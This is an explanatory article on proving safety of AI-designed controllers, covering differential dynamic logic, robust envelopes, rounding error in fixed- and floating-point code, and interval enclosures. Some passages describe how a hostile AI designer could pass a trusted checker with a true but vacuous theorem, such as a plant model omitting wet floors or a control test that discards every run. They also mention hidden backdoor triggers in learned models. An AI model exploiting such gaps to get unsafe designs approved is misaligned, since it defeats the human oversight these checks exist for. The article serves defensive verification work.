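# Proving safety bounds for AI-designed machines: enclosures, floating-point arithmetic and what a proof can guarantee

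## What a safety proof about a machine contains

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a circuit or a whole machine has a stated property. In a safety proof, the property is that some bad event never happens. Chip makers routinely run automatic provers on their designs, and programmers have, with enormous effort, proved an entire operating-system kernel correct. Formal verification has drawn new interest because AI systems now produce software and control systems faster than people can review them, and a proof gives people grounds to trust a design even if they don't trust its designer.

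Take a robot on a straight track with a wall at the end. Many times a second a sensor measures the distance to the wall and the robot's speed, and a small computer works out from those two numbers how hard to drive or brake. The rule it computes is the controller. The motors, wheels and track are the plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical system under control, and plant and controller together, each acting on the other, form the closed loop. Someone wants a guarantee that the robot never hits the wall. A complete argument for that has seven links:

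1. The property. "The distance to the wall stays above zero at all times" will do. "The robot drives carefully" will not, since nobody can prove it or refute it.
2. The plant model: equations for how distance and speed change, with limits on whatever is uncertain. Suppose the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s² of deceleration. From 2 m/s the robot then stops within 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 m.
3. The controller, as a rule about exact real numbers. Roughly: brake before the distance left falls to the stopping distance.
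4. The arithmetic. The computer has only finitely many numbers and rounds almost every result to one of them.
5. The program, which has to compute the rule that the designer wrote down, after a compiler has translated it into machine instructions.
6. The circuit, which has to execute those instructions as the processor's manual describes.
7. The built object. Real brakes on a wet floor may deliver 2 m/s², and the stopping distance is then a full metre.

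Engineers can write everything from the property to the circuit design in symbols, so they can prove theorems about it. For a physical part of the built robot, such as a brake pad, they can only prove theorems about a description of the part, and they need measurements to check that the description matches it.

### What a proof adds to testing

A proof about the robot is a conditional statement. If the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the sensor's error stays within its limits, and the computer executes the program correctly, then the robot never hits the wall in any behaviour the model allows. The model normally allows a range of values. For example, the sensor may be wrong by up to a centimetre, and the braking may be anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s². The proof covers every combination of these values, including those no tester would think to try.

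Testing cannot match that even for this small machine. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Those tests would cover only a single decision of the controller, not a sequence of decisions.

Testers therefore sample, and a sample supports a weaker conclusion. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is too strong, because a car with a true rate of exactly one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and the usual 95% upper confidence limit after such a run is about three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes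 that future conditions will resemble the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Sampling is even weaker evidence when there is an attacker, who can give a machine-learned model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find without already knowing it.

The proof is still conditional on the plant model, and a simple bound shows how much doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the robot makes 100 decisions a second and ε is one in a million, this bound falls to about 90% after 100,000 steps, or just under 17 minutes. The lost 10% comes entirely from possible errors in the model,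 so a longer or cleverer proof would not recover it.

### Sound, complete, vacuous

A verifier is a program that takes a design, a model and a property and returns true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard terms for judging one: a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve unsafe designs, whereas incompleteness only makes a verifier fail to approve some safe ones.

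Many verifiers work by computing an enclosure, which is a set, usually an interval, that provably contains every value a quantity can take. Suppose the model allows the robot to stop anywhere between 0.30 m and 0.50 m from the wall. A verifier that computes the enclosure [0.25, 0.60] has proved the robot safe, because every distance in it is positive. The enclosure [−0.10, 0.90] is also correct, but the verifier must return "unknown" because the interval includes collisions that cannot happen. The enclosure [−40, 90] is a vacuous bound, which is correct but too wide to rule out anything of interest. Sound methods commonly fail by producing vacuous bounds, and the failure is easy to overlook because every line of the calculation is right.

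### An untrusted designer and a trusted checker

The case for using proofs on AI rests largely on the fact that a proof is easier to check than to find. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) divide the work into four steps: discover a good algorithm, write the specification that the code must satisfy, write the code, and prove that the code satisfies the specification. They would give an AI system every step except the specification, which people would write with AI help in making sure that it omits nothing desirable. They add that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

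George Necula proposed this idea in his 1998 thesis as proof-carrying code, software that arrives with a formal proof of its own compliance, so that the recipient can check the proof before running the program. He applied it to modest properties such as type safety (a guarantee that a program never treats, say, a piece of text as a number). Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning can now find proofs for far more demanding properties.

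The checker can stay small because each line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and the checker only has to confirm this for each line. Finding the proof may take an enormous amount of computing or ingenuity, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A person can read that verifier in an afternoon, and nobody needs to read the proof, which may run to millions of lines, or understand the AI system that wrote it.

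For the robot, the AI system would supply a controller and an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the robot can still stop in the distance it has left". The checker confirms that the starting states satisfy the condition, that each step preserves it, and that it rules out a collision. If any of these checks fails, the controller does not run, whether the designer was careless or hostile.

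Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this into a framework called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. The safety specification is the property, the world model corresponds to the plant model, and the verifier supplies the guarantee. Where possible, the world model should err towards including too many behaviours rather than too few. They grade each component on a scale. On the verifier's scale, level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and the next few levels are kinds of testing, up to fuzzing, in which a tool keeps generating new inputs to try to make the system fail. At levels 6 and 7, the method would cover every input if it ran for ever. From level 8, it also quantifies how much it has left uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also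 requires the proof to be short enough for a human to follow. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, and they regard level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, on the ground that people need to understand the checker but not the proof itself.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. The first half is true if the checker is correct and the axioms are consistent. But a hostile designer can instead prove a true theorem that does not guarantee the real machine is safe. If the plant model leaves out wet floors, or if the specification requires a positive distance from the wall only at the instants when the sensor takes a reading, a controller can satisfy the theorem and still drive the robot into the wall. The specification, plant model and checker all belong to the trusted base, which is everything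 that the proof does not itself check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean.

They also argue that proof is necessary. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some run must violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find that run. This is correct for a finite machine with a fixed description, but it puts no useful limit on the length of the proof. Researchers disagree about whether humans or AI can produce such proofs for the systems that matter most.

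### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency, funds work on the scheme through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme that has been running since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, first author of the framework paper, launched it. The original plan had one strand for tools, one for a new organisation that would train AI systems to use them, and one for applications such as energy grids and clinical trials. The larger hope was that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that release an output only after it passes a check of this kind.

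Much of that plan has changed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before its applications closed because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected most of the needed abilities to arrive without his funding. Nora Ammann writes in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18m went to tooling instead. She says the direction also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and the work is due to end in late 2027.

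The applications have moved to cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22m to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Further teams can apply through a rolling call to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and ARIA has a separate red team attack each verified system. Researchers on 22 theory projects are working towards common languages for world models, specifications and neural-network controllers. These languages are also meant to express what ARIA calls proof certificates, which are efficiently checkable arguments that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification.

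This is a mixed result for machines like the robot. ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications (those in which software controls or interacts with physical processes), although the first-phase projects will run to completion. Ammann still lists control systems among the aims for when the tools have matured. Until then, engineers who control physical plants can expect general tools from the programme and whatever the first-phase teams produce. Ammann also concedes in her thesis that a theorem can be true of a model that is wrong. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she argues, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those carefully.

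### Numbers inside the machine

Computer arithmetic can invalidate safety arguments that are correct on paper. A controller is designed with real numbers, but the computer that runs it can represent only finitely many of them, in one of two main formats.

A fixed-point number is a whole number with an agreed scale. For example, a 16-bit word that counts in units of 1/256 of a metre covers distances from −128 m to just under 128 m in steps of about 4 mm. Rounding to the nearest step introduces an error of at most 2 mm, and sums of such numbers are exact if they stay in range. A sum outside the range overflows. On typical hardware, adding 100 m to 50 m wraps round to −106 m, which would put the robot's computed position on the far side of the wall. Some designs hold the value at the top of the range instead. Szász and colleagues mention fixed point as a promising route to verification because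 its rounding error has a known limit.

A floating-point number is a significand multiplied by a power of two, so the spacing between neighbouring numbers grows with their size.

| | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 11 |
| Stored significand bits | 23 | 52 |
| Unit roundoff, u | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Largest finite number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| Smallest normal number | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2⁻¹⁰²² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
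| Smallest subnormal number | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ |

When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the rounding mode determines which of them the machine returns. By default, it returns the nearer one, or the one whose last bit is 0 if both are equally near. The other common modes round up, down or towards zero. Verifiers rely heavily on rounding up and down, because rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up keeps the exact result inside.

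Unit roundoff, written u, is the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation in the default mode. The computed result equals the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ lies between −u and u. Rounding always up or always down doubles the limit. The formula fails at both ends of the range. A result past the largest finite number overflows to infinity, and infinity minus infinity gives a special value called "not a number". Any less-than comparison with this value is false, so a program that brakes if the gap is less than half a metre will not brake when the computed gap is "not a number". At the other end, the subnormal numbers are evenly spaced between zero and the smallest normal number. They have fewer significant bits, so the relative error can be far larger than u, and a proof has to add a tiny absolute error term (2⁻¹⁵⁰ in 32-bit arithmetic) to cover them. Some processors replace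 subnormals with zero to save time. The computed difference of two different numbers can then be zero, so a program that checks that x and y differ before dividing by x − y can still divide by zero.

A small u does not guarantee an accurate final result. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers on either side of 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217 are 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The exact sum is halfway between them, so the default rounding mode picks 16,777,216, and the subtraction gives 0. Rounding up would give 2. In 64-bit arithmetic every step is exact and the answer is 1. The 32-bit addition had a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is within u, and the subtraction had none. The final answer is still wrong by 100%, because subtracting 2²⁴ left a result as small as the rounding error. The same problem occurs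 in 64-bit arithmetic, starting at 2⁵³.

The same sum could arise in the robot. Suppose a wheel sensor sends a pulse for every 0.1 mm of travel, and the program adds 1 to a 32-bit floating-point count at each pulse. After 16,777,216 pulses, or about 1.7 km, adding 1 no longer changes the count. The computed distance to the wall then stops shrinking, even as the robot gets closer. A verifier that treats the controller as a formula over real numbers would find nothing wrong, and its theorem about that formula would be true. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound. They call a verifier "practically sound" only if its bounds hold for the numbers that the deployed machine computes.

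## State the property and how much error it can tolerate

A safety theorem about exact real numbers can still hold for a machine that rounds, provided the safety argument allows for the difference between exact and rounded values. The error budget is the total deviation in sensing, arithmetic and actuation that the proof tolerates. Engineers can work out its size only once they have written the safety property as a formula.

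### From a sentence to a formula

"The robot never hits the wall" leaves out where the robot starts and what its controller may do. A version that someone can prove needs a starting condition, a control envelope (the set of control actions that are safe in each state), equations for the plant, a safe region, and a statement that control and motion alternate for ever. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic, or dL, has notation for all of these. He designed it for systems in which a computer's separate steps interact with continuous physical motion. A safety property in dL usually has this form:

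start → [(control; plant)*] safe

The arrow means "if … then". The semicolon puts the plant's motion after the control decision, the star repeats the pair any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula is true if a machine that begins in an allowed starting state is still in the safe region after any number of rounds, whatever happens in them.

"Control" and "plant" are short programs. A program can set a variable to a particular value, set it to any value, test a condition, or let variables follow a differential equation for some length of time. It can also choose between two programs, run one after another, or repeat one. For example, suppose a robot sets its own velocity v and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. Its control program might be "give v any value, then test that v × T is no more than the distance p to the wall". Its plant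 program is "let p shrink at rate v for any length of time up to T". Because the motion may stop at any moment, "every possible run" includes runs that end partway between two decisions, so the formula rules out collisions between decisions as well as at them.

In dL, a run that fails a test is discarded rather than counted as a violation. If the control program gives v any value and then tests that v is both above and below zero, every run is discarded, and the formula is trivially true of a machine that never moves. A hostile designer could submit that theorem with a valid proof, and a correct checker would accept it, so someone has to check separately that the envelope always permits at least one action.

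### Envelopes, and who writes them

A control envelope deliberately leaves the choice between safe actions open. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a train that can either accelerate or brake as it approaches the end of its track. Each action has a guard, which is a formula for when the action is safe, and *CESAR* presents a method for computing guards automatically. Suppose the train is doing 20 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and decides once a second. It needs 200 m to stop. If it accelerates for one more second, it covers 20.5 m, reaches 21 m/s and then needs another 220.5 m to stop, so the guard on accelerating has to require at least 241 m. Braking needs no guard as long as the train can still stop before the end of the track. If the train has 5 km of clear track, a designer, human or AI, can choose whether it should go faster or save energy without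 changing the safety proof.

Writing the plant equations and the safe region has traditionally taken an expert. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) gave language models 20 undergraduate-level problems about moving objects, described in ordinary English, and asked for a formal model of each. With five attempts per problem, the language models produced at least one correct answer for 14 of the 20 (70%), but someone still had to recognise which attempt was right. Newer language models may do better than this September 2025 result. Even with a much higher success rate, a person would still have to read each formula, because a theorem prover cannot check whether it describes the intended machine.

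*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model more creatively, to propose the safe strategy that a later stage translates into formal constraints. The instructions let the model assume special starting conditions, such as a particular equilibrium point, as long as it states them. An engineer would benefit from reading those assumptions first, because a theorem that holds from one equilibrium point may not hold from the state in which the real machine starts.

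### Checking one round instead of infinitely many

The star in the formula allows any number of rounds, so nobody can check them one at a time. Instead, we can prove that an arbitrary round of control and motion preserves an invariant, and that proof then applies to every round.

The safe region is often not an invariant. The robot in the previous section had brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s². At 0.1 m from the wall and 2 m/s it has not crashed yet, but it needs 0.5 m to stop, so no controller can prevent a crash. The condition v² ≤ 8p does work as an invariant. It means that the stopping distance v²/8 is no greater than the remaining distance p. While the robot brakes at some rate b, v falls at rate b and p falls at rate v, so 8p − v² changes at the rate 2v(b − 4). This rate is never negative if b is at least 4, so the condition stays true throughout braking, even if b fluctuates above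 that minimum. The argument doesn't require solving the equations of motion, which matters for harder plants because many differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula.

The alternative is to compute the reachable set one time interval at a time, but this typically covers only seconds of operation. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

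The VerSAILLE method extends an unlimited guarantee from an envelope to a particular neural network, which is a function with many numbers, often thousands, set by training. First, someone proves the envelope safe in dL or takes such a proof from the literature. The tool ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a monitor formula, which is true only if the envelope permits the chosen action given the current sensor values. Finally, a verifier checks that the network's output satisfies the monitor formula for every state in the invariant. If it does, the network never does anything the envelope forbids, so the envelope's safety proof covers the network too.

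The last check contains no differential equations because the envelope proof already accounts for the plant. An off-the-shelf network verifier could do this check in principle, but those tools accept only linear constraints, and the formula for stopping distance contains a square. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore wrote N³V, which breaks a nonlinear question into simpler linear ones and uses exact reasoning when approximation can't give an answer. The resulting proof applies to a network that calculates with real numbers, but chips can only approximate real arithmetic.

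### A robot that no precision can make safe

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) extend VerSAILLE to controllers that round. They explain the problem using the example of a robot that can change its velocity instantly, so it needs no stopping distance. Its velocity v is positive when it moves towards the wall, and the safe region is p ≥ 0, so touching the wall (p = 0) counts as safe.

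Suppose first that the robot can only move towards the wall. The envelope permits any v from 0 to some top speed, provided that Tv ≤ p. In exact arithmetic, safety follows from the invariant p ≥ 0, which each round preserves because the robot covers at most Tv, which is no more than p.

The actual velocity may differ slightly from the chosen one. At p = 0 the only permitted velocity is 0, so if the robot moves forward at even a millionth of a metre per second, it hits the wall. More bits make the error smaller but not zero, so no precision is good enough, even though the theorem about real numbers is correct. Braking earlier does not help either. If the robot aims to stop 10 cm short, an error of 5 × 10⁻⁶ m/s that always points towards the wall closes the gap in about five and a half hours, and the robot cannot back away.

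This conclusion depends on the model allowing an error even when the chosen velocity is exactly 0. A parking brake that held the wheels still would avoid the problem, but the model would have to include it as a new control action. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert instead let the robot reverse. The new envelope permits any velocity up to the top speed in either direction, but still requires Tv ≤ p. At the wall the controller can now choose −0.25 m/s, so an error of up to 0.25 m/s no longer moves the robot forward.

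### The controller against the error

To find out in general whether an envelope has such a margin, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert treat the problem as a game. Demon controls the machine and Angel controls everything that can go wrong. In each round:

1. Angel shifts the sensor reading, within a fixed limit.
2. Demon chooses an action that the envelope permits.
3. Angel shifts that action, again within a fixed limit.
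4. Angel decides how long the plant runs before the next round, up to T.

Demon wins if the machine never leaves the safe region, however long Angel keeps playing. Most readers would expect the names to be the other way round, but they come from differential game logic, the extension of dL to games, where a formula in square brackets means that Demon has a winning strategy. Angel's errors may all point towards the wall, since they need not be random or independent.

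An envelope is robust if Demon can always win. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove that checking a condition on a single round is enough. For every state in the invariant and every misreading Angel can cause, the envelope must permit some action that stays within the envelope for the true state after any shift Angel can apply. This condition is a statement of real arithmetic, so a computer can in principle always decide whether it holds, whereas dL formulas in general are undecidable.

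For the robot that can reverse, the condition holds for velocity errors up to half the top speed. If the error limit is δ, Demon has to choose −δ or less at the wall, and Angel can change −δ to anything from −2δ to 0, so the robot must be able to reverse at 2δ. If there is a second wall at a distance W from the first, the gap must also be wide enough for this spread, so δT can be at most W/2. With both error limits set to zero, the condition requires a permitted action in every state of the invariant, which is the check needed because of the trap in dL.

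Robustness is still a property of the envelope. A concrete controller doesn't get to search for a safe action, because its formula gives it exactly one for each reading. The requirement on it is therefore that every action it chooses stays safe after every shift. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert use this rule as a stand-in for a neural network:

v = M − 1/(0.01(p + 10))

With M = 10 this simplifies to v = 10p/(p + 10). If T is one second, the robot covers at most 10p/(p + 10) metres in a round, which is never more than p, so the rule is safe in exact arithmetic. At the wall the rule gives v = 0, so any forward error causes a crash. The envelope included a safe action for Demon there, such as −0.25, but this controller doesn't use it.

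An engineer who ran only the controller check would see a failed proof and might spend weeks retraining a network when the fault was in the envelope. In the one-way case, no controller could have passed. But failing the robustness check does not always prove that the envelope is bad. The counterexample may be a state that the invariant includes but the machine never reaches, and a tighter invariant might exclude it.

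### Checking one state by hand, and then all of them

The repair to the controller is to lower M from 10 to 9.5. Let both the sensor and the velocity be wrong by up to 0.25, and put the robot at the wall, so that the true p is 0. The rule gives a higher velocity for a longer distance, so the worst reading is 0.25:

9.5 − 1/(0.01 × 10.25) = 9.5 − 9.756 ≈ −0.256

The worst velocity error adds 0.25, bringing the total to about −0.006. So even with both errors at their worst, the robot backs away from the wall at about 6 mm/s.

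The same calculation works for any distance. At a true distance p, the highest possible velocity is 9.75 − 100/(p + 10.25). After one second at that velocity, the distance left is

p − 9.75 + 100/(p + 10.25) = (p + 0.25)²/(p + 10.25)

A square divided by a positive number cannot be negative, so the robot never passes the wall. The expression is smallest at p = 0, where it gives the same 6 mm, and there the controller can tolerate almost no additional error. With a velocity error of 0.26 instead of 0.25, the robot could hit the wall.

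In exact arithmetic, the rule with M = 9.5 brings the robot to rest about 53 cm from the wall, whereas with M = 10 the robot would keep creeping closer. A designer who wants the robot to dock against the wall therefore can't have this error budget.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, to prove safety with one wall and with two walls 100 apart. They proved each case with velocity errors alone and with both velocity and sensor errors. The theorem therefore covers every implementation that stays within 0.25 of the rule for distances from 0 to 100, regardless of how it calculates.

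### Spending the budget

An error limit gives whoever writes the code a simple target. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used Daisy, a tool that takes a formula and an error limit and generates fixed-point code that provably stays within the limit. Daisy starts with very short numbers and lengthens all of them until its worst-case error bound meets the target. It then tries to shorten individual variables again and keeps the combination with the lowest estimated chip area.

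The first version uses 32 bits per number. Its error is at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, and it takes 68 clock cycles on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure). The error budget of 0.25 is about 47,000 times larger, so safety doesn't require most of that precision. A second version uses at most 17 bits per number, stays within the budget and takes 30 cycles.

Short numbers are enough here. The code truncates, dropping the digits that don't fit, so a number with three binary places is wrong by less than 1/8. The rule's slope is at most 1 for p ≥ 0, so truncating the distance this way changes the velocity by less than 1/8.

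However, the 0.25 limit covers all velocity errors together, including those from the motors. If the motors can miss the commanded velocity by 0.1, the arithmetic can add an error of at most 0.15, and someone would have to run Daisy again with that smaller target. The 32-bit version leaves almost all of the 0.25 for motor error. The choice between 30 and 68 cycles therefore depends on how accurate the motors are, which has to be measured.

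Control engineers split the work in a similar way. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a controller that repeatedly plans a short stretch of the future. A neural network imitates that controller, and its error acts like a disturbance on the control input. If the next state can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, limiting the network's error also limits the disturbance on the state, and the designers build the original controller to withstand that disturbance. The controller's guarantees then hold for any network that stays within the error limit, though proving that a particular network does so is the hard part.

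*Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* includes rounding from the start, so it needs no separate error budget for it. One stage generates a controller that stabilises the plant, and a second searches for an unsafe run. The second stage returns any unsafe run to the first, and the two repeat until the search finds none. The method works only for plants with linear equations. Nexus, the framework in Thevendhriya, Ghosh and Lohar's *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* (2024), combines reachable sets with fixed-point code for neural networks, but its guarantee covers only a finite time.

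### Cars and aircraft

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert also tried their method on networks for adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. In the first cruise-control case, the network can choose any acceleration between hardest braking and hardest acceleration. An earlier proof had shown that its envelope was safe in exact arithmetic, but the envelope was not robust. It allowed the car to close in as long as full braking would still avoid a crash, which works only if the brakes deliver exactly full force.

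Suppose a car is closing at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m. If an error of 1 m/s² reduces the braking to 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m, and a car that the old envelope had let come within 11 m would crash. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope, proved the new one safe and robust, and showed that the existing network satisfies it with an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration.

In the second case, the network only chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, by scoring each option and taking the highest. If two scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding error can change the decision from accelerating to braking, so no error limit can guarantee that the rounded network always makes the same decision as the exact one. The proof instead shows that with errors of up to 0.01, any decision the network makes is safe in the state where it occurs.

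The aircraft system advises pilots when to climb or descend, and has a separate network for each advisory already in force. The full set of networks is unsafe even in exact arithmetic. The two networks that apply after "do not climb" and "do not descend" had passed an earlier proof, and they passed again with errors included. The tolerance is small. The paper gives it as 25⁻³, which would be about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, and Daisy needed 42 bits to meet it.

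| Network | Error limit | Proof time, exact | Proof time, with errors | Bits needed (same for all numbers) | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three options | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 655 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 656 |

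Including the errors made the first proof take more than four times as long, but all four still finished within half an hour. The cycle counts are for the versions in which Daisy had adjusted the length of each number separately. This adjustment took one and a half to two hours per network and saved only 2 to 6% of the bits, with almost no gain in speed. The large saving on the robot was possible because it could tolerate so much error.

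In the first cruise-control case and both aircraft cases, the proofs allow for error only in the output, so they assume that the sensor readings are exact. The proofs also require trusting much more software than the 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. KeYmaera X relies on the commercial program Mathematica for its arithmetic, and N³V relies on three other solvers. Daisy cannot handle loops or arrays, so Teuber, Lohar and Beckert added one program that unrolls each network into a long list of operations and another that puts the loops back.

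The cruise-control network also needs surprisingly long numbers. For the robot's one-line rule, 32 bits kept the error below 0.00001. For the cruise-control network, which has 256 nodes and over 12,000 parameters, Daisy needed the same 32 bits to prove an error of no more than 1.0. Some of those bits are probably needed to rule out overflow. Much of the remaining difference may come from the analysis, which has to assume that thousands of small errors all take their worst values at once.

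## Bound the output of a function

Most checks in a safety proof require an enclosure of the result of a formula whose inputs can each lie anywhere in some range. For the robot, the formula might give the distance left after one second, and the input might be any distance from 0 to 100 m. Computing some enclosure is easy, but getting one narrow enough to use is difficult.

### Interval arithmetic

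Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an interval, and each operation with a rule for intervals:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd

Multiplying intervals requires all four products of their endpoints because endpoints can be negative. For [−2, 3] × [4, 5] the products are −8, −10, 12 and 15, so the result is [−10, 15]. Dividing by [c, d], which must not contain 0, is the same as multiplying by [1/d, 1/c].

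These rules never miss a possible value. To prove this, let x lie in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Adding the inequalities a ≤ x ≤ b and c ≤ y ≤ d gives the rule for sums, and adding −d ≤ −y ≤ −c to the first inequality gives the rule for differences. For fixed y, the product xy is a straight-line function of x, so it lies between ay and by. Likewise, ay lies between ac and ad, and by lies between bc and bd, so xy lies between the smallest and largest of these four products. A longer formula is a sequence of such operations, so if every input lies in its interval, each intermediate result does too, and so does the output.

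A computer also has to round the ends of the intervals outwards. If it keeps three decimal places, the enclosure of 1/3 is [0.333, 0.334]. Multiplying by 3 gives [0.999, 1.002], which contains the true answer, 1. Rounding both ends to the nearest value would give [0.333, 0.333] and then [0.999, 0.999], which does not contain 1. Even with outward rounding, the enclosure may not contain the result that the controller's own chip computes, because the chip may add the same numbers in a different order.

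### The dependency problem

If x lies in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives x − x the enclosure [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0. The same enclosure would be exact for x − y, where y is a separate quantity that also lies in [0, 1]. The rule uses only the two intervals, so it cannot take into account that both came from the same x. This is called the dependency problem, and it is the main reason interval bounds become too wide. When each variable occurs only once in the formula, the rules give the true range, apart from rounding.

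The formula x(1 − x) has the same problem in a milder form. On [0, 1] its true range is [0, 0.25], with the maximum at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts both x and 1 − x in [0, 1], so it puts the product in [0, 1]. The product could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second.

Sometimes it is enough to rewrite the formula. With the repaired controller from the previous section and both errors at their worst, the robot has this much distance left after one second:

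p − 9.75 + 100/(p + 10.25) = (p + 0.25)²/(p + 10.25)

The two sides are equal for every p, but interval arithmetic gives them different bounds. For p in [0, 100], the sum on the left gets a lower bound of about −8.8 m, so a verifier would have to return "unknown". The fraction on the right gets a lower bound of about 0.6 mm. This bound is loose, since the true minimum is 6 mm, but it is positive, so a single evaluation proves that the robot doesn't hit the wall from any of those distances.

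### Narrower enclosures

A verifier that has only the sum can still succeed by cutting the range of p into pieces, bounding the sum on each piece, and taking the union of the bounds. The pieces near the wall would have to be no wider than 6.4 mm. If all the pieces were the same width, it would need 15,600 of them.

Splitting the interval into two pieces already improves the bounds on x(1 − x). On [0, 0.5], the factor 1 − x lies in [0.5, 1], so the product lies in [0, 0.5]. The other half gives the same bounds by symmetry. Four pieces lower the upper bound to 0.375. With any even number n of equal pieces, the upper bound is 0.25 + 1/(2n), so doubling n halves its excess over the true maximum, 0.25.

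Affine arithmetic attacks the dependency problem directly by recording where each uncertainty came from. Every quantity becomes a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. For x in [0, 1], we write x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, and therefore 1 − x = 0.5 − 0.5ε. In x − x the terms with ε cancel and the answer is exactly 0. The product is

x(1 − x) = 0.25 − 0.25ε²

An affine form cannot contain a squared term, so the usual multiplication rule replaces ε² with a new noise symbol that ranges from −1 to 1. This gives the enclosure [0, 0.5]. A program that uses the fact that squares are never negative bounds ε² by [0, 1] instead and gets the exact range, [0, 0.25].

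The mean-value form uses the slope of the function instead. If c is the midpoint of the interval, then f(x) equals f(c) plus (x − c) times the slope at some point between c and x. We don't need to know which point if we use an interval that contains the slope at every point in the range. For x(1 − x) the slope is 1 − 2x, which lies in [−1, 1], and x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The enclosure is 0.25 + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−0.25, 0.75]. On the full range, this enclosure is no narrower than the plain interval, and its lower bound is worse. The mean-value form is meant for narrow ranges, where both x − c and the uncertainty in the slope are small.

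A Taylor model represents a function as a polynomial plus a small interval that encloses the difference between the two. Since x(1 − x) is a polynomial of degree 2, the interval in a degree-2 model only has to cover rounding error. The verifier still has to bound the polynomial, and using plain interval arithmetic for this brings back the dependency problem, giving [−1, 1] for x − x² with x in [0, 1]. Finding the peak of the parabola instead gives [0, 0.25].

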